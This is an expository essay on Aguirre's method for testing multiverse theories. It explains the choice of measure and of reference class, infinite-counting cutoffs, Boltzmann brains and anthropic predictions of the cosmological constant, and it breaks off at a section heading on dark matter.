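# Aguirre on predictions in a multiverse: the choice of measure and of reference class

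## The question Aguirre asks and his seven ingredients of a prediction

In cosmology, a multiverse is a collection of really existing regions, called universes. Each universe is uniform as far as its inhabitants can see and has its own values of the physical constants. Everything astronomers can observe belongs to just one of them. Several lines of speculative physics lead to a multiverse. Some physicists also like the idea because it could explain why our universe suits life so well, but it is unclear how anyone could test it.

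Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, addressed this problem in "Making predictions in a multiverse: conundrums, dangers, coincidences", which he posted in June 2005. It was published in 2007 as chapter 21 of Bernard Carr's collection *Universe or Multiverse?*. Carr says the contributors range from strong supporters of the multiverse to strong opponents, and that many in the part on philosophical issues, which includes Aguirre's chapter, are sceptics. Aguirre fits neither group well. He thinks we may live in a multiverse, but that the predictions physicists had so far drawn from one relied on shortcuts. He therefore sets out what a sound prediction would need.

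The paper grew out of one that Aguirre wrote with the cosmologist Max Tegmark in 2004. They asked how many kinds of dark matter (the unseen material whose gravity helps galaxies form) we should expect to find if the density of each kind varies from universe to universe. The answer depended on how much existing knowledge the calculation assumed: as little as possible, only that observers exist, or everything measured so far. The 2005 paper turns this finding into a general procedure.

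### Why anyone proposes many universes

Physicists measure the constants of nature, such as the mass of the electron or the strength of gravity, and put them into their theories by hand. Some of these numbers seem to have to lie in narrow ranges for life to exist at all. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in *The Multiverse* (2025), gives the cosmological constant as an example. It acts as a repulsion between masses, and if it were much larger the universe would have expanded too fast for stars to form. Or take the ratio between the electromagnetic and the gravitational force. Had it been much smaller, gravity would have pulled the universe back together in far less than thirteen billion years, before life had time to evolve. In several cases, he reports, only values within a few per cent of the actual one are compatible with something life seems to need, like plenty of carbon and oxygen.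 ("Life" here means life with roughly our chemistry, which is already an assumption.)

How did we come to get constants that allow us? Aguirre lists four possible answers:

- We were lucky. The constants could have been almost anything and they happened to come out right.
- Life arises almost anywhere. Then no luck was involved, but there must be possible creatures very unlike us, at home in universes that look barren to us.
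- Something designed the universe, or otherwise fixed its constants with life in view.
- There are many universes with many sets of constants, and we could only ever have found ourselves in one that permits life, much as we could only have found ourselves on a habitable planet.

The last answer has the advantage that physicists have reasons unrelated to life to take it seriously. One reason is inflation, a burst of accelerating expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second, which would explain why space is so nearly flat and why the oldest light in the sky is so even. In many models, an energy field drives the burst, which ends in a region when the field there settles into a state of lowest energy. That region becomes a universe like ours. The regions where the field has not settled grow so fast that new universes never use them up, so the process never ends. Cosmologists call this eternal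 inflation.

String theory, an attempt to unify gravity with the other forces, allows about 10^500 lowest-energy states, by an estimate that Butterfield quotes, and the constants differ from one state to another. String theorists call the collection of possible states the landscape. Eternal inflation is a process that could produce actual universes with these different sets of constants.

None of this is secure, which is a good reason to want a test. Azhar and Butterfield say in *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) that most cosmologists accept that the early burst of expansion happened, but that its cause is much more conjectural and the endless branching into other universes is more speculative still.

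### What a single universe can rule out

Aguirre starts from a candidate theory T, which consists of the physical laws and the starting conditions of the cosmos. T predicts a particular multiverse, but we can observe only one universe. Aguirre asks what we can then conclude about T.

If no universe in the ensemble has the constants we measure, T is false. But Aguirre thinks that checking only whether T allows our universe is far too weak a test, and he explains why with a coin. Someone believes that a coin is fair and then tosses 10,000 heads in a row. A fair coin can produce any sequence, so a person who looks only for impossible outcomes could never reject the claim of fairness, for any coin. Nor could that person prefer the theory that nearly every toss comes up heads, although it is plainly the better one.

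A coin example shows how much information the weak test discards. The probability of 10,000 heads in a row is about 1 in 10^3010 for a fair coin and about 1 in 22,000 for a coin that lands heads 999 times in every 1,000. Both probabilities are small, but a small probability alone doesn't count against a theory, because any exact sequence of 10,000 tosses from a fair coin is just as improbable as the run of heads. The fair coin fails because another theory makes the same outcome more likely by about three thousand orders of magnitude. A multiverse theory could fail in the same way, by making our constants possible but extremely rare when a rival makes them ordinary.

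Aguirre argues that a single outcome can count against a theory if the theory made it improbable enough. This is his reply to the objection that the coin was tossed 10,000 times but we have only one universe. Suppose someone says that an urn holds a million balls, all white except for one red one, and the first ball drawn is red. That one draw is enough reason to doubt the description, even though the description allows for a red ball.

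Butterfield is gloomier about what one can learn from a single case. He compares it to estimating the average height of 10,000 people by measuring one of them. But estimating a distribution that nobody knows is a different job from testing a distribution that somebody has already stated. One person's height is nearly useless for the first job. It can be quite good evidence in the second, for instance if the person is two metres tall and the claim was that hardly anyone in the town reaches a metre and a half. Aguirre's argument needs only the second job, on the condition that T really does deliver a definite distribution for us to test. (Direct evidence of other universes would be better, of course. A collision with a neighbouring universe might have left a mark on our sky, but as of 2016, Azhar and Butterfield reported, nobody had found one.)

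So everything depends on getting probabilities out of T. The probability of what, though, and for whom?

### The seven ingredients

Aguirre's procedure for producing such probabilities has seven ingredients.

1. An ensemble. T has to yield a set of physically real universes. Aguirre supposes that the laws keep the same form in all of them and only the constants change.
2. Parameters. A list of numbers, α for short, describes each universe: particle masses, the strengths of forces, the cosmological constant and so on.
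3. A measure object, M. This is the thing one counts in order to turn the ensemble into probabilities. It might be a universe, a volume of space or a baryon (a proton or neutron, the stuff of ordinary matter).
4. The distribution P_M. For each set of constants, P_M(α) is the probability that an M-object picked at random lies in a universe with those constants.
5. A conditionalization object, O. This is the thing we suppose ourselves to be a random example of when we compare the theory with what we see. Candidates include an observer, a galaxy, or a universe that matches all our measurements so far.
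6. The hospitality factor, N_O,M. It is the number of O-objects per M-object in universes with given constants, so with galaxies and baryons it would be the number of galaxies per baryon.
7. Typicality. We assume that what we observe is what a randomly chosen O-object would observe.

The formula that joins them is short:

P_O(α) = P_M(α) × N_O,M(α), divided by the sum of that product over all values of α

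P_O(α) is the probability that a randomly chosen O-object lies in a universe with constants α. Multiplying converts a count of M-objects into a count of O-objects, and dividing by the sum (an integral, if the constants vary continuously) makes the probabilities add up to one. The typicality assumption doesn't appear in the formula, but it justifies comparing P_O with our own measurements.

Suppose that only the cosmological constant varies, and that it has two possible values, small and large. M is a baryon and O is a galaxy. A tenth of all baryons lie in universes with the small value, but a given amount of matter forms thirty times as many galaxies there as it does where the value is large. Multiplying each value's share of baryons by its relative rate of galaxy formation gives 0.1 × 30 = 3 for the small value and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the large one. Dividing each by their sum, 3.9, gives probabilities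 of about 77 per cent and 23 per cent. A random galaxy is therefore most likely to be in a small-value universe, even though most baryons are in large-value ones, so measuring the small value would not count against the theory.

Physicists have done this kind of calculation for the real cosmological constant. Galaxies are a reasonable proxy for observers there because, as the physicist Steven Weinberg argued and Butterfield retells, the constant can affect the evolution of life only by preventing large clumps of matter from forming under gravity. Once such a clump exists, the constant has no further effect on it. Alexander Vilenkin, a cosmologist at Tufts University, and his collaborators assumed that P_M is flat over the relevant range, varied only the constant, and counted galaxies. They found that a random galaxy lies in a universe whose cosmological constant is comparable with ours, though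 somewhat larger. Aguirre considers this reasoning respectable if one grants the assumptions.

Choosing O in Aguirre's procedure means choosing what philosophers call a reference class. A surgeon who wants to tell a patient the odds of an operation can look up the results for everyone who has had it, for patients over seventy, or for patients over seventy with diabetes. The patient belongs to all three groups, and the odds differ. The group the surgeon picks is the reference class. In reasoning about our place in the cosmos, the reference class is the set of observers of which a reasoner treats herself as a random member. The choice of O sets this class even when O is a galaxy, which then stands in for whoever lives there. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, the philosopher of science Feraz Azhar (2016) states the typicality assumption as the claim that we should take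 ourselves to be typical of any reference class to which we believe we belong. Vilenkin calls this the principle of mediocrity. Philosophers also have competing rules for this sort of reasoning, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, but Aguirre names neither.

Azhar credits Aguirre with the seven steps and reduces them to three problems: how to set up the measure, what to condition on, and how typical to assume we are. The shorter list is more convenient for philosophical argument. Aguirre's list usefully separates out the hospitality factor, which involves most of the astrophysics.

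McCullen Sandora (2025) uses the same kind of calculation in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*. Sandora multiplies the relative frequency of universes with given constants by the number of observers per universe (the hospitality factor), and assumes mediocrity. In Aguirre's terms, M is a universe and O is an observer. Sandora breaks the hospitality factor into protons per universe, stars per proton and observers per star, then asks how likely we were to find a constant at least as large as the one we measure. The number of observers per star depends heavily on what life requires. If the multiverse is real, our being here fits some accounts of habitability and clashes with others, so later discoveries about where life can exist could count for or against the multiverse. By contrast, Sandora says the prevailing view among cosmologists is that the multiverse makes no testable predictions.

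The ensemble and its parameters come with T, if we have a T. P_M and the hospitality factor are difficult to calculate, though better physics could in principle settle both. Aguirre was fairly hopeful about hospitality when O is a galaxy of a specified sort, because astrophysicists understand galaxy formation well enough to work out the numbers for constants within a few orders of magnitude of ours. He was less hopeful about P_M. How to compute it in eternal inflation seemed to him a pretty open problem, and he expected little help from the landscape until physicists understood how one string-theory state gives way to another.

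M and O, by contrast, are choices, and Aguirre finds no obviously correct answer to either. M is harder still when there are infinitely many things to count. Two physicists could agree on every equation in T and still get different predictions from it, because they disagree about whether to count universes or baryons, or whether we are random galaxies or random observers. Typicality is a further assumption, and Azhar does not think we should grant it automatically. Azhar and Butterfield allow that a multiverse theory might supply its own measure, but they think we can hardly expect it to specify what to condition on or how typical we are as well.

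## Choosing what to count, and counting infinities

A physicist must choose what to count before calculating how probable our constants are. Counting universes, the obvious choice in a multiverse, is ambiguous because a large enough uniform region could be considered one universe or a thousand. Aguirre imagines that universes with one value of a constant are 10^10 times larger than universes with another value. We could then divide each large universe into as many as 10^10 pieces and call each piece a universe. This would change the relative odds of the two values by a factor of up to 10^10 without changing the physics.

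Volume doesn't have this defect, since a cubic light year is the same size wherever we draw the borders. Space expands, however, so the answer depends on when we measure each universe. A third candidate is the number of baryons, since baryons last and expansion only spreads them out. But counting baryons leaves out universes that have none, however large they are.

The candidates can give enormously different results. *Multiple universes, cosmic coincidences, and other dark matters*, the 2004 paper by Aguirre and Tegmark behind Aguirre's procedure, lists four things one could count if string theory and eternal inflation are both right. The first is the possible lowest-energy states, or vacua, that have given constants. The second is only those vacua that come into existence somewhere. Their number may differ exponentially from the first because space reaches a new vacuum by quantum tunnelling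 (a jump through an energy barrier), and some jumps are exponentially rarer than others. The third is the volume of space in these universes when inflation ends, which may differ exponentially again because some regions inflate for longer. The fourth is the number of baryons in that volume, which depends on how matter formed. Each number is harder to calculate than the one before. So a physicist who shows that most vacua in the landscape share some property has shown very little about what anyone should expect to see.

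### One small multiverse, four answers

Take a multiverse small enough to count by hand. It has nine universes of type A, each with volume 1, 10 baryons and 1 observer. It has one universe of type B, with volume 100, 100 baryons and 1,000 observers. (The units are arbitrary. Read "one baryon" as some vast fixed number of them.)

| What we count | Total in type A | Total in type B | Chance of type A |
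|---|---|---|---|
| Universes | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Volume | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Baryons | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Observers | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

All four percentages are correct, each for a different question. Suppose we find that we live in a type A universe. This is unremarkable if we count universes, but if we count observers, the odds against it were about 110 to 1, and we may start to doubt the theory. The splitting trick works here too. If we cut the type B universe into 100 pieces of volume 1, the chance of A by universes drops from 90 per cent to 8.

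Aguirre calls it "a small bit of good news" that the choice of M stops mattering once we have settled on our reference class, O. Let O be an observer, and first take universes as M. Suppose type A makes up 0.9 of the universes, with 1 observer in each, and type B makes up 0.1, with 1,000 observers in each. Multiplying gives weights of 0.9 for A and 100 for B, so the chance that an observer is in type A is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or 0.9 per cent. Now take baryons as M. Type A has 0.474 of the baryons, with 0.1 observers per baryon, and type B has 0.526, with 10 observers per baryon. The weights are 0.0474 and 5.26, and the chance of A is again 0.9 per cent. Using volume gives the same result, because each choice of M leads to the same count of observers.

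The one condition is that no O-object may exist without an M-object. If M is baryons, adding a type C universe with no baryons and 50 observers made of something else violates this condition. The share of baryons in type C is zero and the number of observers per baryon is 50 divided by zero, so multiplying the two cannot recover the 50 observers. Starting from universes avoids this problem. Aguirre concludes that M should require as little as possible to exist, which counts against baryons, though they had looked like the most robust candidate.

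If multiverses were finite, the choice of M would now be harmless and only the choice of O would remain.

### Marbles and dominoes

Eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes, and each may be infinite inside. The share of type A is then infinity divided by infinity. Aguirre explains the difficulty with an infinite box of red and blue marbles. If we repeatedly take out one red and then one blue, half the marbles we draw are red. If we take one red and then two blue each time, a third are red, and if we take five red and then one blue, five-sixths are. The box never runs out of either colour, so we can continue each procedure for ever, and the ratio depends only on the procedure. Aguirre calls this the ordering problem. We would like to grab a handful at random, but nobody knows what a random handful of an infinite multiverse would be.

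Alan Guth, a physicist at MIT and one of the founders of inflation theory, considers the reply that some orders are natural and others are tricks. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, he points out that half of the whole numbers are odd if we list them as usual, but two-thirds are odd if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, and the second list also includes every number exactly once. Universes have no unique order of formation, which would seem to be the natural order for counting them. No light signal can pass from the birth of one to the birth of another, and under relativity observers in different states of motion disagree about which of two such events came first. Physicists can therefore slice the multiverse into moments in many ways, and different slicings give different ratios.

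Aguirre and Guth disagree about how much this matters. In his summer school lecture *Measures, Self-Selection, Anthropics, and other conundrums*, Aguirre (2013) recounted a dispute about dominoes that each have a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other. Guth lines them up so that at every moment there are two 1s for each 2, and concludes that a 1 is twice as probable. Aguirre replies that every 2 comes with a 1 by construction, so the probabilities must be equal. The exchange in the slides ends with the two still disagreeing.

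Both of them can have counted correctly in a pattern where each domino shows its 1 in one row and its 2 in the next, and the number of new dominoes doubles with every row. After ten rows there are 1,023 ones and 511 twos. Adding rows never closes the gap, because about half of the dominoes are always in the newest row, and their 2s are in the next row, which we haven't counted. A different way of slicing the pattern could take in all the 1s, or all the 2s.

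Fixing O removes the choice of M, but we still have to choose the order in which to count. Suppose the small multiverse in the table repeats for ever. If we count it batch by batch, 0.9 per cent of observers live in type A universes. But neither type runs out, so we could also count 1,000 type A universes for each type B universe. The share is then 50 per cent, even though O is an observer in both counts.

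### Cutting off the infinity

Cosmologists respond by choosing a rule, called a measure or cutoff, that picks out a finite part of the multiverse. They count what is inside and, with most rules, then let the part grow without limit to find the value the ratio approaches.

The simplest cutoff uses proper time. We imagine clocks scattered over a finite patch of inflating space, drifting apart as the space expands. We count everything that happens before they read some time t, then make t larger and larger. The scale-factor cutoff uses the same drifting clocks, but each tick marks the same amount of stretching instead of the same number of seconds. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, describe this cutoff using a dust of particles scattered over the starting patch, where counting stops once the dust has thinned to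 a set density.

The causal-patch cutoff, also known as the causal diamond, keeps only the region with which a single observer could in principle exchange signals. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel 2011) traces the idea to black holes, where physicists ran into problems by applying their approximate theory of quantum gravity across regions that cannot exchange signals. The infinities of eternal inflation come from such regions, so they may be an artefact of the same mistake. A drawback is that the results depend on where the observer's path begins, whereas the results of the two clock-based cutoffs do not depend on the starting conditions.

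None of these rules follows from an established theory. In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) therefore propose that physicists treat a measure like any other scientific hypothesis, requiring it to be simple, general and well defined, and discarding it if it conflicts with observation.

The proper-time cutoff fails badly. New universes form inside inflating space, whose volume grows so fast that at any given time nearly all universes are newborn. Bousso and colleagues compare universes that have reached our age of 13.7 billion years with universes that have reached only 13 billion. The younger ones had an extra 700 million years to form before the cutoff. The fastest-growing regions expand by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each direction roughly once every Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Since 700 million years contain about 4 × 10^59 Planck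 times, and expansion in three dimensions triples the exponent, there are about e^(10^60) younger universes for every one as old as ours. Each younger universe may contain fewer observers, but not few enough to offset that factor. Even observers one minute younger than we are would vastly outnumber us.

This is the youngness paradox. Even in Guth's version, which assumes slower growth, the number of universes multiplies by exp(10^37) every second. A civilisation one second more advanced than ours would need a universe one second older, so we could be practically certain that there isn't one anywhere in our visible universe. Guth says this might explain why nobody has heard from aliens, but he finds it more plausible that the measure is wrong.

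The scale-factor cutoff avoids the paradox because every region stretches by the same amount per tick of the clock, so fast-growing regions gain no advantage. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) gives the pessimistic response that the scale-factor clock is the only one in a continuous family of possible clocks that removes this advantage. A slightly different clock would again give fast-growing regions an exponentially large advantage, and it seems odd for physics to depend on such a choice.

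### Boltzmann brains

Another test concerns the far future. The expansion of our universe is speeding up, and if this goes on, space will become practically empty. Even then, De Simone and colleagues explain, space keeps a temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and random fluctuations will very occasionally assemble something complicated, such as a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call such freak observers Boltzmann brains. Freivogel estimates that empty space would take about 10^10 × exp(10^92) years to produce a copy of the Earth. But if the universe lasts for ever, the number of Boltzmann brains in a given expanding region grows without bound, while the number of ordinary observers there is finite.

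Suppose that, under some measure, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Countless brains then share an ordinary observer's exact memories and thoughts at any given moment, so she can't rule out that she is one of them. Given their relative numbers, she almost certainly is one, and she should expect her next experience to be incoherent. Since the world stays orderly instead, De Simone and colleagues conclude that physicists should reject such a measure.

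Their own scale-factor cutoff gives a finite ratio, which can be small, depending on the landscape. Freivogel states that the surviving measures require every vacuum to decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. As far as anyone knew in 2011, the landscape met this requirement. The test therefore applies to a measure and a theory T together, and if the pair fails, we may not know which is wrong.

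Physicists still use the test. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) limits how long each cycle of its model universe can last by requiring that Boltzmann brains not outnumber ordinary observers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects this reasoning. It argues that observers who start from a suitable general-purpose rule of induction will take themselves to be ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains is no reason to reject a model. This objection concerns which observers we should count ourselves among. It does little to defend the proper-time cutoff, which already fails when we compare ordinary observers with slightly younger ordinary observers.

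### What elimination has left

By 2011 the method had narrowed the field. Freivogel reports that several measures conflict with observation and that some of the others are equivalent, which leaves two or three distinct proposals. The causal patch gives the same results as the light-cone cutoff, which is based on light signals, provided that the observer's path starts in the most stable vacuum with a positive cosmological constant. The scale-factor cutoff likewise matches a rule that counts events within a fixed volume around a single path. In a 2013 lecture, Aguirre agrees that many measures are arguably ruled out and that many are equivalent, but says it is unclear how to choose the correct one.

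The convergence is encouraging because the surviving rules looked quite different at first, but their agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right. Freivogel has two worries about them. First, both rules seem prone to predict a negative cosmological constant, though ours is positive. Second, an exponentially growing multiverse always has a fixed fraction of its observers near the cutoff, like the half-finished dominoes. Some observers therefore reach the cutoff before they die, and if we take the cutoff literally, time could end for us.

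The philosopher Chris Smeenk doubts that even a unique measure would be enough. In *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology* (2013), he argues that successful predictions of this kind show only that the general idea of a multiverse is compatible with what we observe, and can't distinguish between competing theories. This worry is more pressing if physicists choose a measure by eliminating those that don't fit our observations, because the same fit can't count again as a success for the multiverse. A measure derived from a theory of quantum gravity would be much better evidence, but Janssen still calls the measure problem unsolved in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026).

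In the meantime, physicists pick a measure and work with it. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), for instance, uses the causal patch and counts the baryons inside it, because the number of baryons in the whole multiverse is infinite.

Recent papers disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, write that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Shimon (2026), in *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology*, says that proper-time, scale-factor, causal-patch and light-cone measures give widely varying predictions. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of examples. Shimon's list includes the proper-time cutoff, which the youngness paradox had already discredited. Tomberg and Dimopoulos study a model in which every region ends up in the same vacuum, and they note that the problem is less severe there than in a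 landscape of many vacua.

Even in this easier case, the interpretation of Tomberg and Dimopoulos's result depends on the weighting. They examine a popular class of inflation models designed to produce black holes in the early universe, and find that typical models in this class inflate eternally. Such a model contains a smooth universe like ours, but if we weight regions by volume, the typical place where life could arise is very uneven on large scales, which is not what astronomers see. A physicist who accepts volume weighting should therefore give up these models. Rejecting it allows the physicist to keep them, but Tomberg and Dimopoulos point out that the physicist can then no longer explain how inflation got started by saying that inflating regions, however rare at first, come to fill nearly all of space.

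## Choosing whom to count ourselves among

If cosmologists agreed on a cutoff, they could compare the numbers of universes, baryons or galaxies with given constants, but they would still have to decide which of these we are a random example of. Aguirre and Tegmark arrange the options by how much we take for granted before using the theory to make predictions.

### Three questions and what each one costs

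In bottom-up reasoning, we assume as little as possible and predict what we should see if we are, say, a random universe or a random baryon. In anthropic reasoning, we predict what a random observer should see. In top-down reasoning, we take everything measured so far as given and predict the result of the next measurement. One theory can therefore give three different predictions.

Bottom-up reasoning tests a theory most severely, and it can reject a true one. Aguirre points out that a random point in space has a density of around 10^-29 grams per cubic centimetre, while we live at one of the very rare points where the density is about 1 gram per cubic centimetre. If we treated that as a failed prediction, we would have to reject ordinary cosmology. We keep it because we can see plenty of other dense places and it is obvious why we live in one. We can't see other universes, but we might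 live in an unusual one for the same reason.

Top-down reasoning has the opposite fault, since it can lead physicists to keep a false theory. Aguirre imagines a theory that makes two wrong predictions. It predicts that the cosmological constant, Λ, is almost certainly much larger than the value astronomers found in 1998, and that the mass of the dark matter particle is almost certainly more than 1,000 GeV, about a thousand times the mass of a proton. Experimenters then measure a mass of 1 GeV. A physicist who takes the observed Λ as given rejects the theory because of the mass. A physicist who had done the calculation in 1997 would already have rejected it because of the 1998 value of Λ. A physicist who invents the theory after both measurements takes both results as given and has no reason to reject it.

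The order of the measurements can also affect whether the theory passes. Suppose the theory is right about the mass and wrong only about Λ, and a physicist starts to consider it when experimenters have measured just one of the two. The theory will pass the remaining test if they measured Λ first, but fail if they measured the mass first.

Taking a measurement as given also means giving up on explaining it. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, distinguish prediction from explanation. To explain a constant, we ignore our measurement of it and let it vary among the observers we count, whereas to predict one we use everything we know. In the mid-1990s astronomers knew that Λ was at most about four times the density of matter. If every value up to that limit was equally likely, there was a 95 per cent chance that Λ exceeded 0.2 times the density of matter,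 and it turned out to be about 2.3 times that density. So top-down reasoning can be sensible for forecasting a measurement, even though it is a poor way to judge a theory.

Anthropic reasoning excludes most universes because nobody is there to observe them, but this depends on what counts as an observer. Aguirre and Tegmark note that if any living thing counts, the theory also predicts that we are most likely insects or bacteria. In *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, Trotta and Starkman ask whether the ancient Egyptians count as separate observers from us, or whether human civilisation is a single observer that passes down its records.

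Physicists therefore count a proxy, such as galaxies or stars. This works if changing a constant changes only the number of galaxies, but it usually changes their properties too. A larger Λ makes galaxies rarer and, on average, smaller, because it stops their growth at late times, when the massive ones form. We then have to decide which galaxies suit life, and we can easily end up assuming that only galaxies like ours do.

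*Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) rejects counting observers as hopeless and considers only whether intelligent life can exist in a given universe. This yes-or-no test is still a weighting, because it gives a universe with one inhabited planet the same weight as one with billions. It also makes our value of Λ look less typical. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues point out in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* that some small galaxies formed so early that they would exist even if Λ were about 5,000 times today's density of matter. If all values up to that limit are equally likely, the chance of one as small as ours is about 1 in 2,000.

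### Counting galaxies or counting observations

The cosmological constant, Λ, is the best case for anthropic reasoning. Most calculations vary only Λ and give it a flat prior, which means that equal intervals of Λ are equally likely before we count observers. Weinberg justifies this by arguing that zero is not a special value and that the range in which observers can live is tiny compared with the range physics would lead us to expect. Almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over so small a range.

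The galaxy count by Vilenkin and his collaborators uses this prior. In their version, Garriga and Vilenkin count the matter that ends up in large galaxies, consider only positive values, and obtain this distribution:

P(Λ) = (√π / Λ1) × erfc[(Λ/Λ1)^(1/3)]

Here erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0. Λ1, which is about three times the Λ we observe, sets the scale at which galaxies become scarce. Integrating the formula gives a 72 per cent chance of a Λ at least as large as ours, and a median of about 2.6 times ours.

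In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, Starkman and Trotta keep the flat prior but weight each universe by the maximum number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. The chance of a Λ at least as large as ours then drops to about 9 in a million.

The reason is thermodynamic. When Λ is positive, an observer can gather energy only from a limited region, and space never cools below a minimum temperature. A smaller Λ makes the region larger and the minimum temperature lower. Once Λ is far below our value, dividing it by 100 gives an observer ten times as much energy and cuts the energy needed for each observation to a tenth, so 100 times as many observations are possible. Under a flat prior, each tenfold step down in Λ contains a tenth as many universes, but each of those universes allows ten times as many observations. Every step therefore carries the same total weight, down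 to the smallest Λ that physics allows.

Starkman and Trotta put the smallest possible Λ at about 10^-377 of ours, based on the estimated number of string-theory vacua. This leaves 377 tenfold steps below our Λ, while above it the weight soon becomes negligible. If the smallest possible Λ were instead a thousandth of ours, their formula would give a probability of about 6 in 1,000, more than 600 times higher. The result also depends on when intelligent life appears, rising to 5 in 10,000 if it appears at a tenth of the universe's present age and falling to 4 in a trillion if it appears at ten times that age.

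Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than the usual one, and conclude that anthropic reasoning cannot explain Λ. They argue that a civilisation would find it hard to stop observing Λ, because looking up the value or telling it to one's descendants should count as observing it. They accept that measuring it once and never again would also be reasonable.

A more serious problem is that nearly all the observations in this count happen in the extremely distant future, after space has cooled to its minimum temperature. We measured Λ while the stars were still shining. Even in our own universe, a random observation from this count would look nothing like ours, so we have good reason to count only early observations. The advantage of a tiny Λ then largely disappears, because it came from the energy that observers could save for later. The figure of 9 in a million therefore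 shows how much can depend on the choice of O, but it is not a good estimate of how surprising our Λ is.

### From large galaxies to all the stars

The galaxy count also has problems. Bousso and colleagues ask why it should matter how efficiently a universe turns baryons into observers if it has infinitely many of both. They also find that the prediction for Λ depends on the smallest galaxy that can support life. The observed Λ is nearly a thousand times below the median if galaxies of 10 million solar masses are large enough, and still 22 times below it if life needs a galaxy as large as ours, about a trillion solar masses.

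That is well above the median of 2.6 from Garriga and Vilenkin's formula, although they also count large galaxies. Λ1 is proportional to the cube of the density contrast, the lumpiness of the early universe on the scale of a galaxy. Doubling the contrast multiplies every Λ in the distribution by eight, so a fairly small disagreement about the contrast would account for the gap. The contrast is also greater on small scales, which is why small galaxies can form at a larger Λ.

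Counting stars avoids the choice of a minimum size. *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016) weights universes by the mass of their stars and finds a 6.7 per cent chance of a Λ as small as ours. It concludes that this is large enough for the anthropic explanation to remain viable. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024), Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser count every star that will ever form and get only 0.5 per cent.

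Their result comes from how slowly star formation declines as Λ grows. About 27 per cent of baryons eventually become stars when Λ is between a hundredth of our value and our value. The share falls below 5 per cent only when Λ is more than 100 times ours. Under a flat prior there are far more universes in that upper range, and many of them still make plenty of stars. Sorini and colleagues compare their figures with those of other groups, including simulations by Barnes and colleagues (2018) and Oh and colleagues (2022):

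| Calculation | What it counts | Median Λ (ours = 1) | Chance of a Λ no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga and Vilenkin | Matter in large galaxies | 2.6 | 28% |
| Oh and colleagues | Stars | 8 | 13% |
| *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* | Stars present after 15 billion years | 9 to 12 | 7 to 10% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Stars, per unit of mass | 45 to 59 | 2 to 2.5% |
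| Barnes and colleagues | Stars in a causal patch | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86 to 93% |
| Sorini and colleagues | All stars ever formed | 539 | 0.5% |
| Starkman and Trotta | Possible observations | Far below 1 | More than 99.99% |

Barnes and colleagues obtained both of their results from the same simulated universes, so the jump from 2 to about 90 per cent comes entirely from the cutoff. The remaining differences between the star counts come mostly from astrophysics, and better models could resolve them. Sorini and colleagues' model, for example, doesn't explicitly include the energy that growing black holes release into their galaxies. That energy might suppress star formation most strongly in universes with a large Λ, which would make our value less unusual.

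The result also depends on the prior. If Λ is the energy of empty space, it is proportional to the fourth power of an energy scale, and one could put a flat prior on that scale instead of on Λ. The chance of a Λ as small as ours then rises from 0.5 to 39 per cent. Sorini and colleagues warn against choosing a prior because it gives the right answer, and they know of no good independent argument for this one.

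How bad 0.5 per cent is depends on the rival theory, as it did with the coin. Garriga and Vilenkin compare their multiverse with a theory in which Λ took a single random value, with no selection by observers. The observed value favours the multiverse by a factor of at least 10^60. Sorini and colleagues' distribution is about forty times lower than Garriga and Vilenkin's at our value, which still leaves a factor of more than 10^58. A theory that required Λ to be close to the measured value would do better than both, but no one has such a theory.

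### When several constants vary

All of these calculations hold the other constants fixed. Sorini and colleagues suggest that letting more of them vary might rescue the anthropic explanation, but it could easily make things worse. A lumpier early universe would form galaxies sooner, before a large Λ could interfere. Bousso and colleagues note that the allowed Λ increases as the cube of the initial lumpiness, so a universe ten times as lumpy could have a Λ a thousand times as large.

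Aguirre had taken this much further in 2001, in *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments*. Our universe began hot and has more than a billion photons for every baryon. He considers universes with far fewer photons per baryon, in which galaxies form earlier and are denser, and the Big Bang itself can produce heavy elements. He requires a star that has a fair amount of elements such as carbon and oxygen and burns for at least five billion years without anything disturbing its planets, so his argument doesn't rely on exotic life. If the photon-to-baryon ratio and the lumpiness can vary along with Λ, universes with 10^17 times our Λ could arguably meet this standard.

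Under a flat prior, a value of Λ up to 10^17 times ours is 10^17 times as likely as a value no larger than ours. Even if observers were a trillion times scarcer in cold universes than in ours, cold universes could contain most observers, unless the priors for lumpiness and photon number, which nobody knows, made such universes extremely rare.

Letting another constant vary doesn't always undermine an anthropic explanation. Aguirre reports that the explanation of Λ survives if neutrino masses vary too, but fails if the lumpiness varies, unless the prior for lumpiness strongly favours small values. In his 2013 lecture he called many anthropic successes "fragile and provisional". This seems right for Λ, since the explanation can fail when another constant varies.

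### One kind of dark matter or several

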